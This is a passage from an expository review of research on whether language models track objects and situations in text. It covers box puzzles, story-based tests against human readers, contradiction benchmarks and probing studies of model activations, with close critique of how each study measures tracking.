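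OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a version of it with additional training on code. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama clearly beat the Llama 2 models they came from, and DeepSeek-Coder beat DeepSeek. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it adjusts in training.) Code Llama 7B and CodeGemma 8B gained very little. Size alone can't explain that, since DeepSeek-Coder also has 7 billion parameters, but it had trained on 2 trillion tokens of code, four times as many as Code Llama. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, although some of the mathematics datasets were tiny by comparison. The best model got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

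An earlier result had already given one reason to doubt the 2024 findings, which suggested that a model needs a great deal of code to keep track of a few objects. Kim and Schuster had further trained T5, a small model trained mostly on text, on the box puzzles, and it became nearly perfect on new puzzles of the same type. The same network without the earlier training on text learned little more than to answer that the box was empty. T5 must therefore have learned something useful for tracking from ordinary text, even if this showed only after practice with boxes.

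### Forty-eight people and a lot of tidying up

Nobody had given the box puzzles to a group of human readers. Kim and Schuster concede that most people couldn't keep track of seven boxes from memory, though the two researchers had no trouble with the text in front of them. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that solving the puzzles is more like running a program than reading, and replace them with short stories that both people and models can attempt.

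In one story, Sophia is tidying her room. She puts a key into a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box, moves the photo to a bag, and then glances out of the window. The model is asked where the key is.

The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first level, one object goes into one place, and at the second it moves once more. The third level, which includes Sophia's story, has two objects and three places. The fourth has three objects, whose movements interleave, and three places. The fifth has four objects and four places. Drożdż and Heilbron tested people on only the first four levels because people already found the fourth hard.

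Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and then 15 seconds to read and answer the question. Half the questions were open, and the other half offered two places to choose from. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth on the open questions, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the others. The more complex stories were also longer, so the questions covered objects at different points in the story. How recently the story had mentioned an object made no reliable difference, but complexity still did. These figures probably overstate people's accuracy slightly, because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task.

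Where people chose between two places, models were given the story with each of two endings, such as Sophia later picking up the key from the box or from the basket. The test recorded which ending the model gave the higher probability, so the model didn't have to understand that someone was asking it a question. Accuracy in the Pythia base models rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. GPT-3, which failed the box puzzles, is more than 400 times that size. Smaller models also did worse on the more complex stories, as people did. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect at every level, including the fifth.

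Models reach human-level accuracy much later on open questions. Base models did no better than chance. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 averaged 65.6% and the 32-billion-parameter version 93.5%. People averaged 75.3%, although they weren't tested on the fifth level. Tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on open questions by as much as 52 percentage points but didn't raise its scores on the two-ending test, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that base models already track objects and that tuning only teaches them to answer questions about where the objects are. That is plausible, but the two-ending test may also just be easy.

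A model might say the key is in the box because keys and boxes often occur together in text. To test this, Drożdż and Heilbron also wrote stories in which the postcard became a "pothlard" and the letter a "lunter", and others in which someone puts a volcano or justice into a drawer. The models assigned the stories with nonsense words a probability at least $10^{17}$ times lower than the ordinary ones. Yet the models' accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, so word association of this sort can't explain the results.

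The result also weakens the claim that tracking requires specialised training on code, but it doesn't show that a model can learn tracking without any code, because Pythia and OLMo 2 both had some in their training data. The two tests also differ, in that one accepts only the complete contents of a box and the other requires the location of a single object.

### The last place mentioned with the object

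A model could follow a simple rule and name the last place the story mentioned together with the object, even when the object is a pothlard. In Sophia's story, that place is the box, which is where the key is. Drożdż and Heilbron print 22 example stories, one for every combination of level, object and type of question, and the rule gives the right answer in all 22. Since each story fills names, objects and places into a fixed sequence of events, the rule very probably works for the whole test.

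A cruder rule, naming the last place mentioned in the story regardless of the object, fails on five of the eleven open-question examples. For instance, the rule gives the bag as the location of Sophia's key. The test therefore shows that models connect places with the right objects.

A model may not need even that much when it chooses between two endings. In nine of the eleven printed pairs, the wrong ending has someone take the object from a place where it has never been. In three of these, the story hasn't mentioned the place at all. For example, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and in the wrong ending she takes it out of a drawer. A model could pass most of these items by preferring any place already linked to the object, whether or not the object was still there. This makes the figure of 410 million parameters less impressive.

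When a test offers fixed options, the scoring itself may also favour the right one. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), small, untrained fill-in-the-blank models score about 42% on one multiple-choice test of entity tracking, far above the nominal chance level, because the scoring is sensitive to how long and how common the options are. Their scores also rise as the puzzles get harder. Drożdż and Heilbron's test doesn't seem to have this problem, since the smallest Pythia model did barely better than a coin toss on it.

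The last-mention rule uses the events in the story, but it needs only the textbase and the order of the statements. It also takes a transformer very little computation. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) prove in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* that a single attention head in an idealised transformer can pick out the most recent token that set a value.

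The rule fails when something moves without the text naming it, as Anna's letter does when she hangs up the coat. This also happens in a version of the box puzzles from Kim and Schuster. For example, Box 2 contains tea, and a later sentence moves the contents of Box 2 to Box 6 without mentioning tea. Petty and colleagues have puzzles about people in rooms. Suppose Carol is in the studio. Alice enters the canteen, and Taylor moves to wherever Alice is. Alice then joins Carol in the studio, and Carol moves to wherever Taylor is. Carol is now in the canteen, but the text never mentions Carol and the canteen together.

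| What the text tracks | Last place mentioned with it | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia's key (Drożdż and Heilbron) | the box | the box |
| The tea (Kim and Schuster) | Box 2 | Box 6 |
| Carol (Petty and colleagues) | the studio | the canteen |
| Anna's letter | the coat | the hall |

Models do worse when a move doesn't name the objects being moved. On the version of the test that includes such moves, GPT-3.5 beat the guessing program when few changes had affected a box, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of changes grew. GPT-4 did considerably better. These puzzles also include ordinary moves, so a fair overall score doesn't prove that a model can handle moves with unnamed contents. The specially trained T5 model, for example, made nearly all its mistakes on questions that depended on such a move.

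### Models of 2026

Petty and colleagues also tested four commercial models from 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, a variable keeps its first value throughout. In the second, new values overwrite old ones. In the third, a variable changes by a stated amount, so its new value depends on its current one. In the hardest, pairs of variables swap values, which is what makes Carol's puzzle difficult.

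All four models did well on the first two grades, which the last-mention rule can solve. On the other two, where the rule fails, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

That doesn't mean the models use the rule, since they did better on shorter inputs, where the rule would also have failed. Ten thousand tokens is many pages of nothing but updates, and a person would need to take notes to follow it. But the results do count against the idea that these models keep a reliable running record of everything the text describes, because the length of the text would then matter much less.

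Petty and colleagues tested open models with 7 billion parameters without training them on the task. The models scored about 90% on overwritten values but did no better than chance on swaps, however short the text. The wording also made a large difference. Some small models were nearly perfect on the easiest grade when the numbers were hidden in a passage of prose, but close to chance when the same puzzle was about cells in a spreadsheet. A model that had worked out the situation should score about the same on both versions.

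### Small changes to a conversation

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) test this sort of fragility in conversations. They ask a yes-or-no question about a dialogue, make one small change to the dialogue, and ask again. In one dialogue, somebody asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and "he didn't" becomes "he did". The seven types of change also include swapping two objects, turning "all" into "some" or "and" into "or", altering a number, and adding an odd detail, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when people clap.

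A model passes only if it gets the original conversation and every altered version right. The best models passed 49% of the time on the conversations that Vashistha and colleagues altered by hand. The researchers conclude that the models' internal picture of a conversation is brittle.

The detailed scores suggest that models fail largely because the pass mark is very strict. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the two best, correctly answered 79% of the questions about original conversations and 74% of those about altered ones, so the changes lowered its average only slightly. A model that gets 75% of its answers right, and whose errors fall at random, will get all five versions of a conversation right only about 24% of the time ($0.75^5 \approx 0.24$). Phi-3.5-mini also didn't just repeat its original answers. If it had, it would have done worse on changes that reverse the correct answer than on changes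 that leave it the same, but it scored 74% on both.

The benchmark does show that a single right answer is weak evidence that a model has understood a conversation. Llama 3.2 3B was right on 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17% of those whose answer was "yes". It mostly answered "no", which still made it right about half the time. The study tested only GPT-3.5 and open models of no more than 16 billion parameters, so its scores are of little use for judging the models of 2026. Those models would also be worth testing on several versions of each conversation.

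### When the answer takes shape

A model that passes all these tests, including the ones with unnamed moves, is doing more than word association. But right answers on a question-and-answer test don't show when the model worked them out.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that models make more errors as changes accumulate. To test whether this was only because the situation had become more complicated, the experiment also skipped the early changes and started the model from the situation they would have produced. Complexity alone didn't account for the decline. However, the decline doesn't show whether models update incrementally or assemble the situation on demand, because both predict it. A running record can pick up an error at every update, and a model that works backwards from the question has more statements to find and put in order.

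*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B can follow long series of updates when they write down the intermediate states, while GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 8B lose track after a certain number. A model that writes down each state is updating incrementally, but it keeps the record in its output. Its success doesn't show that its activations would contain the same record if it read the story without writing notes.

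Evidence from inside models suggests that they assemble answers to the box puzzles on demand. This evidence also led Tang and colleagues to try puzzles that the original test had left out, such as one with a pill in each of two boxes. After reading that someone had removed one pill, models that could solve the ordinary puzzles often omitted the other pill from their answers too.

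## Tests with stories that contradict themselves

The box puzzles include a question about what a box contains, and a model can start working out the answer when it reaches that question. Contradictions can show whether earlier events affect a model even without a question about them. If a story has said that Mary is a vegetarian, the model should assign a lower probability to "Mary ordered a cheeseburger", and it assigns that probability whether or not it is asked anything. Researchers have also asked models whether a story is consistent, and have counted the contradictions in stories that models write.

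### Mary's cheeseburger and Tim's jeans

De Langis and colleagues ran the fullest test with Mary's story, giving six models 25 pairs of short stories. Rizzella and O'Brien had used 18 of the pairs with human readers, and the other seven were new. The two stories in a pair differ only in a passage near the middle, and both later contain the same target sentence. In 15 pairs, one version of the passage gives a character a trait that clashes with the target sentence, as Mary's diet does. In the other 10, the target sentence clashes with the setting. For example, Tim puts on old faded jeans for dinner at a formal restaurant.

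All six models found the target sentence less predictable, on average, when it contradicted the story. The measure was perplexity, which for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right).
$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On the 18 original pairs, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 6.3 to 11.7 when the clash was with a trait and from 16.0 to 31.3 when it was with the setting.

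The increase is larger for settings, and probes also detected those contradictions more accurately. Human readers spent about the same time reading both kinds of target sentence. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely more on general knowledge, such as how people dress for restaurants, than on what a story has established about one character. In the psychologists' terms, the models would be relying more on a schema than on a situation model.

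But the perplexity figures don't really support this. The target sentences about settings were harder to predict even in the consistent stories, and since perplexity is an exponential, the increases should be compared as ratios. Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity roughly doubled for both kinds of contradiction, and in two of the six models, the proportional increase was larger for traits. The human comparison is also weak, because it averages over consistent and contradictory stories and so doesn't show how much either kind of contradiction slowed people down. The remaining evidence comes from the probes, which were trained on only 10 pairs of stories about settings.

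The models did much worse when they had to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7:

| Model | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating, consistent story | Rating, contradictory story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
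| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap. De Langis and colleagues report it as 1.66 points, but the averages they print are 1.86 apart. Four of the six models had a gap of less than one point. Asking for a plain "true" or "false" didn't help. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes led them to object to harmless details. For example, when a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks, Qwen3 8B flagged it as odd.

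A high rating doesn't prove that a model missed the contradiction, since a story with one strange dinner order might deserve a 6. People also react to contradictions that they don't report, slowing down at them but then accepting the story as consistent.

### Where the signal goes

A probe at the end of the target sentence could distinguish the two versions at least 80% of the time, while a probe at the end of the story was much less accurate, and in some models little better than chance. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the model may lose the information as it processes the rest of the story, or that the information may stay at the target sentence, where attention can retrieve it if it is needed to answer a question.

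The vectors at the target sentence stay in the key-value cache, so "losing" the information can only mean that later tokens don't retrieve it, even when it would be useful. De Langis and colleagues see some support for this in Llama 3.1 70B, which did well on the probe at the end of the story and also gave the best ratings. Three of the smaller models fit the same pattern, with weaker probes at the end of the story and almost no gap between their ratings. The other two models don't fit it. Qwen2.5 72B did as well as Llama on that probe, but its ratings were less than half as far apart. Qwen3 8B was close to chance on the probe, yet it separated the stories better than Qwen2.5 72B did. This is easier to explain if Qwen3 8B retrieved the earlier text while reasoning about the question, which would be assembly on demand. Six models are too few to settle this. A better test would block the question's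 tokens from attending to the target sentence and check whether the ratings change.

The probes might also be detecting surprise rather than contradiction. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both, and the stories include no events that are surprising but consistent, such as a vegetarian winning the lottery, so de Langis and colleagues couldn't separate the two. They also needed access to activations, so they could test only open models. The largest of the six has 72 billion parameters, and four date from 2024.

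### The apple Megan didn't eat

Surprise can also be misleadingly low. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, study this with short Dutch texts that psychologists had written for experiments on "coherence illusions", in which a text that makes no sense seems to make sense because something in it resembles what comes next. In one text, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby. She eats one piece and doesn't eat another. The next morning, the text continues, she "again" ate an apple. There are four versions:

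| Megan ate | She didn't eat | Does "again" fit? | Surprisal at "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes | lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes | second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no | second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no | highest |

Takmaz and colleagues tested ten models with up to 9 billion parameters, six of them made specifically for Dutch. Across 36 sets of texts like Megan's, every model produced the order in the table. The illusion appears in the third version, where Megan has eaten no apple, but the mere mention of one made "apple" less surprising than in the fourth version. People also read the word more easily in the third version than in the fourth. In two of the models that Takmaz and colleagues compared with eye-tracking data, surprisal predicted how long people looked at this part of the sentence.

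Word association explains the difference between the third and fourth versions, but not the one between the second and third. Both of those mention one apple and one pear, and the apple comes later in the third, which if anything should make "apple" less surprising there. The models still assigned "apple" a lower surprisal in the second, where Megan had eaten one, but this requires only a textbase because the text states what she ate. The models were also less reliable with the Dutch word for "too", where the Dutch-only models gave similar surprisals for the two corresponding versions.

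The model may even use the same mechanism for genuine and false links. Takmaz and colleagues switched off 25 attention heads in a Dutch GPT-2 model that had behaved differently in the third and fourth versions. Surprisal then changed in the first three versions but not in the fourth, where no apple had appeared earlier.

Surprisal does reflect more than which words have appeared. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 predicted human reading times best when it could see 500 to 1,000 tokens of earlier text. When they replaced repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns, making it harder to tell who was who, the longer context lost 20% to 40% of its benefit.

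### A bag that nobody knitted

A model writing a text has to avoid contradictions without anyone pointing them out. Early models often contradicted themselves within two sentences. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 openings such as "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The next sentence could sensibly say that the shirt is blue, but not that the hat is. People nearly always chose correctly. GPT-3 beat chance, but its choices often changed when the shirt and the hat swapped places or the negative part came first. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation more than half the time, whichever item Mary had found.

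Schuster and Linzen also had the two largest models write the next sentence, starting with "The". An annotator examined references in GPT-3's sentences and found that about 21% were to something whose existence the opening had not established. Given an opening in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, for example, GPT-3 wrote that the bag was not stuffed. Schuster and Linzen thought more training data alone was unlikely to fix this.

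In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) tried to keep models from contradicting themselves by making them represent the situation explicitly. Their method, SituationSupervision, has two forms. They trained BART, a small model, to also output facts about the situation, such as which doors were locked, from the same internal representation it used to continue the text. They prompted GPT-3 with examples so that it wrote down such facts before continuing.

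For most kinds of text, people have to write such facts by hand, which is expensive. Li and colleagues therefore supplied them for only some of the training texts and filled in the rest automatically. For a text $T$ followed by a continuation $T'$, the model proposed several descriptions $S$ of the situation, and the method kept the one that scored highest on

$$
p(S \mid T)\; p(T' \mid S).
$$

The first factor favours descriptions that fit the text so far, and the second favours ones that make the actual continuation likely. For example, if the player of a game goes on to open a door, the door probably wasn't locked.

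One test was a text adventure in which a player searches a house for an object. After training on 1,000 examples, BART produced a possible next action 79.4% of the time. This rose to 83.4% when the game's software supplied descriptions of the situation for half of the examples and the automatic method filled in the rest. Adding 9,000 examples of plain text instead improved BART about as much. GPT-3 improved from 67.4% to 75.6% with only 12 descriptions from the game, though Li and colleagues could afford to run that experiment only once. In the version they published in 2023, the largest reduction in errors is 16%.

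When BART had to state every fact about the house, it scored 78.0%, slightly worse than with no descriptions at all. In a version without the automatic filling-in, it improved most when the descriptions covered only facts that the player already knew and that affected what could happen next. For example, they would include a key within reach but not a chest in another room. Human readers' situation models are selective in a similar way.

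### Finding holes in fairy tales

Models have since become much better at tracking objects such as hats and bags, so researchers now test them on longer stories. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted plot holes in old fairy tales and legends. They took a fact from a story's opening, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten story. Human checkers kept only the stories with a real contradiction.

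Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a story was flawed 76% of the time on stories of up to 1,200 words, half of which were flawed. This matched a group of English undergraduates. Most other models did worse, and some did little better than guessing. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, at 61%. More reasoning usually didn't help. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

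People's mistakes were mostly overlooked details. The models also reported contradictions that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing or an animal in a fairy tale talked. They easily found two statements that seemed to conflict but failed to work out that the story allowed both. A simple program that compared every pair of sentences for contradictions had the same problem and scored 53%. Deciding whether two sentences conflict requires some idea of the situation they belong to.

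Ahuja and colleagues then had models summarise fairy tales or retell them in modern settings, and used their best detector to look for plot holes. In the retelling test, it flagged 14% of the original tales and between 27% and 53% of the retellings. In one summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that a dragon was in a year-long sleep and then that it chased the prince. Both statements are faithful to the original, but the summary left out the event that made them compatible, which was the dragon's brothers waking it.

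### Contradictions per ten thousand words

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of contradictions in models' own stories. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, looks for contradictions and has to quote both passages, such as one describing Elena's eyes as green and a later one describing them as brown. GPT-5 made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories, compared with 0.31 per 10,000 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

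The true rates are higher, because the checker misses many errors. It found 55% of the 1,000 errors that Li, Guo and colleagues planted in other stories. But two professional novelists found only 14% on average, so a typical reader of GPT-5's stories would probably notice almost nothing wrong.

Errors of fact and chronology were the most common. The contradicted fact usually appeared in the first third of a story, and the contradiction came around the middle. In two Qwen models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in the passages with errors, meaning that the model's probabilities were spread over more possible next words. This doesn't justify Li, Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models don't make these errors unknowingly, because a writer has many options whenever a name, number or colour comes up, and these are also the places where it's easiest to contradict an earlier page.

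Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested newer models with a modified version of ConStory-Bench. GPT-5.6 Luna, writing 10,000 words in one go, made 8.0 errors per 10,000 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 9.3. Even when each type of error was counted only once per story, as in ConStory-Bench, Luna's rate was nearly 50 times GPT-5's. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the judging. These error rates are mainly useful for comparing models within one study.

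Wan and Chen also had the models write chapter by chapter from an outline while keeping a structured record of each character's location, goals, knowledge and possessions, the past events that still mattered, and the setups that had yet to be resolved. The model could read earlier chapters only by looking them up. DeepSeek's errors fell from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words, and Luna's from 8.0 to 6.8. The error rate didn't noticeably rise in stories of up to 100,000 words.

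Both models contradicted themselves more often when they wrote a story in one go than when they worked mainly from notes, even though writing in one go kept the whole text in their cache. The outline and the chance to correct earlier chapters may explain some of the improvement. But DeepSeek still made 9.2 errors when it worked from an ordinary running summary, and it also had an outline then. Luna, however, did as well with the summary as with the structured record.

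In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system that checks each scene against a record of the story before accepting it. They report that it reduced GPT-5's error rate by 78% in stories of about 3,000 words. But the sample was only 20 stories, and the figures work out to two errors without the system and one with it. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing, with roughly ten errors without the system and one with it. GPT-5.4-nano made no detectable errors at that length with or without the system.

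These improvements are what we would expect if models mostly assemble the situation on demand, since a reliable internal record would make the notes largely redundant. A question about Elena's eyes prompts a model to look for their colour, but nothing comparable prompts it when it has to mention the colour in chapter nine. A written record supplies the fact at that point.

If a contradiction lowers the probability a model gives a sentence, the model must be using the earlier text, but the example of Megan's apple shows that word association can explain some of this effect. Reporting the contradiction is better evidence of a situation model, because the model has to compare two passages and determine that they can't both be true. But it can do this after it gets the question rather than while reading, and missing a contradiction proves little because people often miss them too. Avoiding contradictions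 over thousands of words is harder still, since the model has to use the right fact without being asked for it. Even then, a consistent story might come from a record that the model kept up to date, or from looking back at the relevant text when needed.

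## Reading the state of a story out of a model's activations

If a language model keeps a record of the situation as it reads, that record should be in its activations before anyone asks a question. Researchers have used probes to look for it and often reported high accuracy. But a probe can score well because most of the answers are easy, or because the probe works out the situation itself instead of reading it from the model.

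### Seven beakers and a text adventure

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of situations in the activations of two small models, BART and T5. Each text in one of their datasets, Alchemy, first lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid. For example, the first might have one unit of green and the second two of red. The text then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on these texts to predict the next instruction, then froze them and trained a linear probe to read off from their activations the colour and amount of liquid in each beaker after the last instruction.

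The probe for a beaker used only the vectors of the words that first described it. If the opening list gave the third beaker four units of blue, the probe had to predict that beaker's final contents from the vectors of those words. This couldn't work in most of today's models, where a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. But BART and T5 have an encoder that reads the text in both directions, so the vectors for a beaker's description can reflect what happens to the beaker later.

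The probe got roughly 75% of the beakers right in both models. It got all seven right at once 7.6% of the time in BART and 14.3% in T5. When Li and colleagues ran the probe on vectors from an untrained network with random weights, it still got 64.9% of the beakers right.

The other texts came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. A player may not have explored the whole house, so the probe had to judge whether statements such as "the door is locked" or "the key is in the chest" were true, false or unknown. It judged every statement correctly for 95.2% of the objects and pairs of objects with BART, and 96.9% with T5.

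Li and colleagues also checked which words held the information. In Alchemy it was mainly in the beaker's own description. Slides by Andreas (2021) show that a probe reading only the colour word in that description was right 74% of the time in one model and 68% in the other. A probe reading the next beaker's colour word instead was right about a third of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common contents. In TextWorld, by contrast, a probe could judge whether the chest was open almost as well from the words "old key" as from the word "chest".

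The last experiment tested whether the models used this information. Li and colleagues wrote two texts with the same opening list, one in which somebody empties the first beaker and one in which somebody empties the second. They took the first text's vectors and replaced the ones for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. The mixture should represent two empty beakers, which neither text described. Given the mixture, T5 wrote instructions of which 75% made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts. For BART, 58% did, compared with 20% and 16%.

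### Most of the beakers hadn't changed

This is the earlier study that Kim and Schuster criticised when they designed their box puzzles. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents when Li and colleagues probed them. The probe read the model's activations at the words that stated those contents. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in it. The probe was correct for 86.8% of the beakers in these two groups. For the remaining 12.4%, it had to combine the starting contents with the changes, and it was correct 3.1% of the time.

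In the breakdown Li and colleagues had published for BART, the probe was right about 87% of the unchanged beakers and 55% of the changed ones. The 55% may look better than it is, because two thirds of the changed beakers ended up empty. A probe that got 81% of those right, and only 3% of the others, would also score 55% across all the changed beakers. When the BART probe was wrong, its most common mistake was to predict an empty beaker.

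The TextWorld score has a similar weakness, because many facts never vary. The chest of drawers, for example, is always in the bedroom. Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer from the training games, without reading the story, would score 88.5%. These fixed facts also help explain why it hardly mattered which object's words the probe read.

In the experiment with edited vectors, the beaker always became empty because someone had drained it. Kim and Schuster conclude that the word "drain" affected the beaker's representation, but not that the representation contained the beaker's full state. This objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that the models bound an event to the object it happened to, because the effect of "drain" was attached to the right beaker and changed what the model wrote next. To show that the models also tracked the contents, someone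 would have to repeat the experiment with, say, a beaker that ends up with three units of red after some pouring.

The thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' predictions instead of probing their activations. The models did worse than the probes had suggested, which could mean either that they didn't represent the situation or that they represented it without using it to make predictions.

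### When the probe does the work

Anna's story contains enough information to work out where the letter is, and so does any set of vectors that preserves the story's words. A powerful enough classifier could therefore learn to work out the letter's location from those vectors, even if the model had only stored the text.

Besides the linear probe, Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder, the part of the model that writes text, to state the contents of the beakers from the same frozen vectors. It got all seven beakers right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. Li and colleagues suggest that BART may encode some of the situation in a form that a linear probe can't extract. But the decoder may have worked out the contents by following the instructions itself. It got nothing right with vectors from an untrained encoder, so training must have made the vectors more useful,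 though perhaps only by giving the decoder a clearer record of the instructions.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these labels had nothing to do with grammar, the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's scores on the two tasks selectivity.

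| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes label parts of speech equally well, but the second probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe can learn almost any labelling. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, so a high score needs something to compare it with.

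Random labels can show that a probe memorises words, but not whether it can work out the state of a story from the words alone. The natural control for that is to give the probe the story's words without the model's processing and measure how well it does.

### The football in the garden

Liu ran this control in 2026. The stories come from bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated texts in which four people walk between six rooms, picking up and putting down three objects. Some stories are hundreds of sentences long. Liu ran Qwen2.5 7B on them and saved one vector from a middle layer at the end of every sentence. The task was to say where each object was at that point.

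A linear probe that read one of these vectors at a time was 42.0% accurate and never got a whole story right. Liu's main decoder was 98.1% accurate and reconstructed 82.8% of the 1,200 test stories without a mistake.

The second decoder doesn't predict the object's location directly. It predicts which room each person is in and who is holding each object, then applies the same rule as for Anna's letter, so a carried object moves with its holder. The decoder also considers the whole sequence of sentences when it predicts rooms and holders. For one person, it gives each possible sequence of rooms $r_1, \dots, r_T$ a score and picks the highest. Leaving out a term for the starting room, the score is

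$$
F_1(r_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \Big( F_t(r_t) + H(r_{t-1}, r_t) + M_t(r_{t-1}, r_t) \Big).
$$

Here $F_t$ measures how well a room fits the vector at sentence $t$. $H$ measures how common it is to stay in a room or move from one to another, and $M_t$ measures how strongly sentence $t$ indicates such a move. Mary's predicted room can therefore stay the same after a sentence about John and change after one about her.

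Consider a story of four sentences:

1. Mary goes to the kitchen.
2. Mary picks up the football.
3. Mary goes to the garden.
4. John goes to the office.

The second column of this table shows what the vector at the end of each sentence would contain if it encoded only what that sentence reports. The other columns show what the decoder can extract from these vectors.

| Sentence | Event in the vector | Mary is in | Football's holder | Football is in |
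|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary enters the kitchen | the kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| 2 | Mary takes the football | the kitchen | Mary | the kitchen |
| 3 | Mary enters the garden | the garden | Mary | the garden |
| 4 | John enters the office | the garden | Mary | the garden |

A probe given only the fourth vector can recover that John is in the office, but nothing about the football. The third vector wouldn't be enough either, since it encodes Mary and the garden but not the ball. The decoder succeeds because it keeps a running record that Mary picked up the ball and hasn't put it down, so the model only has to supply the events.

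Liu's other results include a fairer comparison than the gap between 42.0% and 98.1%, since the second decoder was also much larger, learned from different labels and had the rule for carried objects built in. A small neural network that read each sentence's vector separately was right about people's rooms 50.9% of the time and about who held an object 74.6% of the time. When Liu let the same kind of network link its predictions from one sentence to the next, these figures rose to 98.7% and 99.4%. With the rule applied, accuracy on the objects' locations rose from 46.2% to 98.1%. Linking the predictions could not have helped so much if each vector had held the whole situation in an easily readable form. Even the room a person was in, which these stories often state outright, frequently could not be read from a single vector.

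Liu then replaced Qwen's activations with the word embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors that enter the model before any layer has processed them. The decoder scored 98.5%, slightly better than with the activations. It could evidently track the situation from the words alone, so its success is almost no evidence of what Qwen represents. Model size didn't matter either, since the decoder scored 98.0% with activations from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen. A version of the decoder that used only the sentences so far still scored 97.3%, so its success didn't depend on looking ahead in the story.

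The low scores are therefore more informative than the high ones, but they are limited because Liu used only one layer and one position per sentence. If Qwen records at the word "garden" that Mary is there, it may leave that information in the cache instead of copying it to the end of every later sentence. Assembly on demand would work this way, and it also fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that models gather the contents of a box only after a query about it. Liu doesn't report how a linear probe does on the plain word embeddings, so it isn't clear how much of the 42.0% reflects tracking by Qwen.

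### Readable but unused

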